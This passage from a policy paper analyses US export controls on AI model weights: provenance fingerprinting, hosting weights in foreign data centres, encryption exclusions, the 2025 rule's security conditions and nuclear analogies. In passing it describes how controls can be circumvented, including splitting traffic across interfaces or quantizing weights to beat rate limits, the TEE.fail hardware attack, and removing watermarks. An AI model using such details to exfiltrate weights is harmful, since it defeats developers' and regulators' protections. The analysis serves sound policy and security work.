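Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that compares models by sampling their weights. For a 15-gigabyte model, it reads at most 300 megabytes and stores a summary of about 1.5 megabytes. A regulator could keep such a summary for each licensed model without holding the weights. The tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model. In one case it estimated shares of 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent, where the merged model's maker had published shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent.

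A foreign company may refuse to hand over its weights, but Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) showed in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that a model's answers alone can be enough to tell whether it was derived from another model. They gave two models the same random prompts and counted how often both chose the same next word or part of a word. If the suspected descendant agreed with its supposed parent significantly more often than with unrelated models, they concluded that it was derived from that parent.

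| Study | What the tester needs | Wrong accusations | Missed descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Both models' weights | At a rate the tester chooses | None of 69 related pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both models' weights | None in 107 unrelated pairs | None of 13 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | 5–10% of accusations | 10–20% |

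The perfect scores for modelDNA come from small samples. A tool that missed a fifth of all descendants would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding 13 out of 13. modelDNA also found no match for a model whose makers had expanded their starting model from 32 layers to 48, and the tool's developers left that case out of the score. Nikolić's team tested over 600 models, but the largest had 4 billion parameters, and the team assumed nobody was trying to evade the test.

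More recent papers address two other weaknesses. *Who Built This Model?*, by Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), compares more than 110 pairs of models and finds that earlier weight tests recognize models with a shared base but often confuse one developer's separately trained models with unrelated ones. Its own measure separates these groups better. Heavy fine-tuning weakens some older fingerprints, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a fingerprint that stayed a near-perfect match for every fine-tuned copy in its tests.

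Comparing weights can't detect distillation, so other methods are needed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested whether a teacher's answers were more predictable to a suspect model than to an earlier version of it. They picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 models they had distilled themselves. Without the earlier version, the same measure did worse than random guessing. A laboratory could therefore make detection much harder by keeping earlier versions of its model secret. The experiments covered only models with a single teacher.

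A developer can also prepare by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in its model's answers. A student model trained on those answers may pick up the pattern. In tests for *Watermark Basins* (2026), researchers could set the rate of false accusations beforehand, and the actual rate was about the same. But Rawat's team notes that further training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

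Good statistical evidence may not settle a dispute between companies or governments over whether one model derives from another. In July 2025 *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei's model appeared to derive from Alibaba's. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from its online repository, and no neutral party could repeat it. Nuclear partners avoid some of this difficulty because they agree on the accounting rules beforehand and the IAEA takes its own measurements.

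These tests can help prove a retransfer, but they can't prove that section 734.9(l) applied, because they don't show which chips a laboratory used. To prove that, BIS would need purchase records, cloud bills or a witness. US-labelled uranium can't be told apart from other uranium by inspection either, but both governments have agreed to keep records of it.

### Reach and enforcement

Critics can fairly object that selling a chip shouldn't give the United States a lasting say over what the buyer makes with it. Other countries could copy the idea, and China could claim consent rights over any model that an American company built from Chinese open weights. The best reply is that BIS limited its claim to closed models above a very high threshold, and that a control only on weights trained in the United States would push training abroad.

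BIS could also have put the claim in the terms of sale, which would have made it look more like consent. It already required some chip buyers to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the listed destinations enough computing power to train a frontier model. A buyer could similarly promise to ask before sending weights abroad. That promise would bind the buyer by agreement, as Part 810 contracts do, but it would not bind a laboratory that rented the chips or bought them second-hand.

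A broad claim also gives foreign laboratories a reason to avoid American chips. When strict US munitions rules covered American satellite parts, European manufacturers advertised satellites that contained none of those parts. Laboratories had fewer alternatives in 2025 than the satellite makers did, because they needed thousands of advanced chips and US rules covered most of the good ones. They will have more alternatives as Chinese chips improve.

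Enforcement is the harder problem. BIS cannot search a server in São Paulo without local permission, and customs officers have little to find when a copy is sent over an encrypted connection. BIS can still refuse to let a company buy more chips, or put it on the Entity List. A cloud company with American suppliers and customers has a lot to lose from these penalties, and if it sells access to a model, investigators can send the model prompts and compare its answers with the original's. The control would be weakest against the users the government fears most, such as a foreign intelligence service running the model in secret, because they have less to lose and investigators cannot prompt their copy.

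## Hosting weights in foreign data centres

A US developer may want to run its model in Europe so that customers there get answers sooner. BIS accepted in its 2025 diffusion rule that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Suppose a developer in California puts a 2-terabyte copy of its closed weights in a data centre near Oslo. A Norwegian company owns the building, the developer still owns the copy, and customers see only the model's answers. The weights have been copied out of the United States without being sold to anyone.

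### Exporter, consignee and custodian

The developer is the exporter. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) defined the exporter as the person in the United States who, as the party with the main interest in the transaction, decides on and controls the sending of an item. It concluded that a cloud company does not become the exporter when a customer stores data on its machines or moves data off them. Microsoft takes the same position in *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a guide for its cloud customers. So the developer still has to work out whether it needs a licence, even if it rents all its servers in Norway.

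The consignee, the party that receives the export, is less obvious. In the 2025 licence exception for weights, BIS defined the "ultimate consignee" as whoever owned the item. A developer that kept ownership of its weights would therefore have been both exporter and consignee. The Norwegian company is a custodian. It holds the drives but does not own the weights on them. Nuclear regulators would look first to the custodian, because their rules on guarding and accounting for material apply to whoever has it.

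Several companies may also share custody of the weights. BIS noted that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips and run the network security. Under the 2025 rule, it wanted the owner of the chips to apply for a data centre's approval and to name any other companies whose promises it needed. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own approval.

Local technicians who maintain the servers do not necessarily receive the weights. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), BIS decided in 2011 that letting a foreign national monitor and maintain a cloud company's servers is not a deemed export of the customers' content. That opinion concerns what the technician learns and does not settle whether the developer exported the file by sending it to Oslo.

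### What encryption changes

The developer may not have exported the weights if it encrypted them properly. Section 734.18 of the EAR, BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, excludes end-to-end encrypted technology and software. The encryption must meet FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or be at least as effective. The data must not be deliberately stored in an arms-embargoed country, but it may pass through one on the internet.

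"End-to-end" means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and recipient can be the same, so a developer can send weights to itself. When it adopted the section, BIS (2016) allowed companies to decrypt data within their own boundaries, for example to scan it for viruses. But each boundary must lie within one country. Otherwise a company could call its worldwide network a single boundary and send unencrypted weights from California to Oslo.

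The exclusion does not cover commodities. If BIS classified weights as a commodity, sending the encrypted file to Norway would be an export even if nobody there could open it. Under the present rules, a developer who carries the file there on a drive exports the drive, which is a commodity, but not necessarily the weights on it.

An encrypted backup of the weights fits section 734.18 easily. A working copy is harder to fit, because a machine in Norway has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The section mentions sending, taking and storing, but not running.

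The exclusion can still apply when someone decrypts the file abroad. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of questions and answers, describes a US company that sends encrypted technology to an American employee in Britain. This is not an export, even if the technology would normally need a licence for Britain, and the employee will presumably decrypt the file there. If a British colleague gets access, the company has released the technology to a foreign person and needs the same permission as for an export to Britain.

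Whether the developer has exported the weights therefore depends heavily on whether only its US employees hold the decryption keys. If they do, and the developer runs its own machines near Oslo, it has a good argument that it has exported nothing. The argument is weaker if those employees work for a Norwegian subsidiary, which would probably count as a foreign person. The argument fails if the host's administrators can read the decrypted weights from the machines' memory, because the weights are then unencrypted outside the developer's boundary.

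A promise by the host not to look at the weights would not make the exclusion apply. Although BIS does not treat potential access as a release, it treats sending inadequately encrypted data across a border as an export, whether or not anybody reads it.

The table shows how these rules apply to five arrangements, assuming that weights are technology or software and that sending them to Norway would normally need a licence.

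| Arrangement near Oslo | Has the developer exported the weights? |
|---|---|
| Encrypted backup, with the keys in California | No |
| Developer's own machines, which only its American staff can open | Probably not |
| The same machines, after a Norwegian engineer inspects the weights | Yes, by releasing them to her |
| Host's machines, which the host's administrators can open | Yes |
| Host's machines, with the weights decrypted only inside protected chips | Unsettled |

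BIS does not control keys as separate items, but a developer that gives the host a key, knowing that this will release the weights, needs the same permission as for the weights themselves. If a hacker steals a password and downloads the file, BIS holds the hacker responsible for the release, not the developer, unless the developer conspired in the theft or knew it would happen. The exclusion therefore does not require the developer to protect the file beyond encrypting it well.

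### Weights inside protected hardware

Protected hardware might let a developer use a foreign company's machines without trusting the company. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes a "trusted execution environment" as a region of a processor that hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The developer's key server in California would first require proof from the chip of which software it was running. If it was the right software, the server would send a key that only the protected region could use. The host would supply the building and the electricity but would never see the weights.

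The developer could argue that the protected region is its own security boundary in Norway, and that the host, as a third party, never gets the means of decryption. This argument fits the purpose of section 734.18, which is to keep outsiders from seeing unencrypted data. But BIS had company networks in mind when it wrote about boundaries, and a small region inside somebody else's chip is unlike a typical company network. None of the twelve questions BIS answered about the section in 2016 covers this case. A cautious developer would ask BIS for an opinion before relying on this argument.

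The hardware also has to protect the weights from the company that owns it. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from the protected regions of recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the hosting company has. Protected hardware makes theft harder, but someone still has to monitor the people in the data centre.

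### Where the 2025 rule allowed storage

In the diffusion rule, BIS set conditions for the data centres themselves. They are in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, a set of guidelines for operators with advance approval from BIS. The main security paragraphs, 14, 15 and 18, also applied to companies that used the licence exception for weights without seeking approval.

Under paragraph 8, an approved operator could keep the weights of models covered by entry 4E091 at any facility in the 19 listed destinations. It could also use facilities elsewhere, except in Macau and arms-embargoed countries, if a company headquartered in a listed destination owned or operated them and they complied with the three security paragraphs. Because either owning or operating was enough, a French company could have run the weights in a building that belonged to a Brazilian one.

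BIS did not restrict API access here either. It said it would not stop approved operators from offering API access unless BIS also put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

### Guards, vetting and dedicated machines

Paragraph 14 required compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and several extra controls. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, an accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. That is quick enough to catch someone carrying a drive out, but in that time a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send more than half of a 2-terabyte model.

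The same paragraph required operators to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as weights. Entry 4E091 did not require a licence to export those techniques, so a host could have had to guard a technique that its owner was free to send abroad.

Paragraph 18 required operators to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Anyone who had worked for a private company from one of those places needed additional checks. These tests were based on employment history, whereas the deemed export rule is based on citizenship and residency. A German who had once worked for a Chinese ministry would therefore have been excluded. A Chinese citizen could have passed if she had spent her whole career at German companies.

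Paragraph 15 required operators to store the weights on devices that no other organization used, and to log how people used the system. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights.

### The six-month test

If an interface was fast enough for somebody to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, which it had to review and secure against extraction. For a 2-terabyte model, the dividing line is:

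(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (182.5 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

This is about 127 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection but fast for text. A user who receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, takes 200 bytes a second, so an interface could serve roughly 630 such users at once before reaching this rate. A busy chatbot would exceed that number of users, but it already gives access through a narrow API. The test would have mattered more for engineers' tools, such as remote logins and backup systems, which can normally copy whole files at full speed.

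The limit has two weaknesses. A thief who first reduced the model to one byte per parameter would need only three months at the same rate. BIS also wrote the test to apply to each interface separately, so ten interfaces that each sent 100 kilobytes a second would all pass, even though together they could send out the whole model in 23 days. A limit on the site's total output would have avoided this second problem, but it would be hard to set because a large data centre sends out so much legitimate traffic.

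BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with the three security paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. Before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce any of the rule, so no host ever had to meet the six-month test.

### Training models for foreign-owned customers

A customer can also train a model in an American data centre and then take the weights abroad. For this reason, red flag 28 in the 2025 rule warned that cloud companies should ask certain foreign-owned customers whether they planned to export the models they trained.

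Suppose a Brazilian company rents chips in Texas, trains a model above the 10^26 threshold and downloads the weights to São Paulo. The Brazilian company has arranged the export, but BIS warned that the cloud company could be guilty of aiding and abetting a violation if nobody had a licence.

The red flag was a considerable change from the 2009 opinion, under which cloud companies did not have to ask about a customer's nationality because providing computing power is not an export. Cloud companies were now expected to find out who owned their customers, how much computation the customers were using and where the result would go. The two positions are compatible, since a company that is not the exporter can still be an accomplice to someone else's violation.

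The cloud company learns a customer's plans only at the start. A customer can honestly answer that it will keep the weights in Texas, then change its mind a year later. A contract that required notice before any large transfer would have been more useful than a single question.

### What nuclear law asks of the host state

Nuclear law gives the host government much more to do. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225, make each state responsible for the laws, licences and inspections that protect nuclear material in its territory. The company that holds the material guards it under the state's supervision. The recommendations are not binding on their own, but under Part 110 the NRC allows exports only if the recipient country protects the material at least as well as they recommend. The NRC judges the country as a whole, using visits, exchanges of information and written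 assurances from its government.

The IAEA also grades protection by the type and amount of material. A site with 2 kilograms or more of plutonium is in the top category and needs a secure inner area, round-the-clock guards and forces that can stop an armed theft, while a site with 100 grams needs much less. BIS had only one level of security for weights, so a model just above the 10^26 threshold needed the same protection as one trained with ten times as much computation.

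| Duty | Exported nuclear material | Weights under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Set the security standard | Host state, at or above INFCIRC/225 | BIS |
| Guard the site | Company | Company |
| Check compliance | Host state's regulator | Private assessor, with audits by BIS |
| Promise the United States that the site is secure | Host state | Company |
| Respond if the guards are overwhelmed | Host state | Nobody under the rule |

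The rule involved some host governments. BIS could approve an operator from outside the listed destinations only if the operator's government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, the operator could lose its approved status. But most of the duties applied only to companies. A company that broke them could lose its approved status, be refused chips or export licences, or face other penalties under US law.

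The lack of state duties matters most when the host government is the threat. Paragraph 14 told operators to have procedures to "prevent seizure of chips", but a data-centre company cannot stop its own country's police. The developer's best defence is to stop sending keys, so that the servers lose the weights when they lose power. If the host government had promised the United States that it would protect the weights, seizing them would at least break an agreement, just as a nuclear partner would break one by reprocessing American fuel without consent.

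### What governs hosting now

For most of 2026 the hosting conditions were in the regulations but had no effect. In February the law firm Morgan Lewis warned data-centre companies in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the current administration or a later one could still enforce the rule. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows the full text still in place on 26 August, before the reported repeal in November.

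If entry 4E091 is no longer in force, closed weights probably fall into EAR99, the BIS residual class that includes technology no control-list entry covers. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, sanctioned companies or certain weapons programmes. A developer could then host its weights in Oslo or Abu Dhabi without applying to BIS or meeting any federal security standard for them.

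An is-informed letter could change that in a day, as one did for Anthropic in June. Section 734.18 would then matter again. The letter would cover a working copy on the host's machines, but probably not an encrypted backup abroad.

BIS's standard first licence condition bars the recipient from passing the item on, or changing its end user or end use, without authorization. A host with permission to run a model for hospitals might therefore need new permission to run it for the Norwegian army. A licence's expiry date normally limits only the original export. Unless BIS added a condition forbidding it, the host could keep running the weights for the approved purpose after the licence expired.

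American hosts have one further duty wherever their servers are. BIS pointed out in 2009 that US persons need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist the development or use of chemical or biological weapons, even if the service is not an export. This is one of the few parts of the EAR that resemble Part 810's control on assistance. But the duty depends on what the host knows, and a host that runs a model inside protected hardware may know very little about what customers ask.

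Recent US agreements with foreign governments deal mainly with chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to guard against the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The announcements did not set out terms for storing weights, though the guards and customer checks that protect chips may also help protect weights stored at the same site.

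A chip export permit could also include explicit terms on model weights. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft rule that Commerce withdrew in March would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. Officials could then have set hosting conditions in every country, including those where chips now need no licence.

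The American AI exports programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications to foreign buyers. Each package must include measures to secure the models, but companies propose those measures themselves. The order also requires participants to comply with existing export controls, which set no security standard for weights if the 2025 conditions no longer apply.

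### How secure the developers are

Few legal duties are in force, so a foreign copy is about as secure as the developer chooses to make it. The usual measure is the set of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional criminals who take easy opportunities. SL3 is meant to stop organized cybercrime groups and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 their top-priority operations. RAND judged at the time that SL5 was not yet achievable. According to the Mercatus Center, RAND recommended protected hardware of the kind described above for SL4 and SL5.

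When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including limits, much like those in paragraph 15, on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The standard was meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Anthropic may have improved its security since then, and a company's description of its own controls is weaker evidence than an outside test.

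These limits matter more abroad. A foreign intelligence service that wants weights stored in California has to break in or recruit an insider. If the weights are in its own country, it may be able to get a court order, place an officer among the technicians or seize the servers. A developer that meets SL3 at home would therefore need something closer to SL5 in a country whose government it did not trust. Few commercial data centres are likely to offer that, so for the most capable models, the choice of country may protect the weights more than any security condition placed on the data centre.
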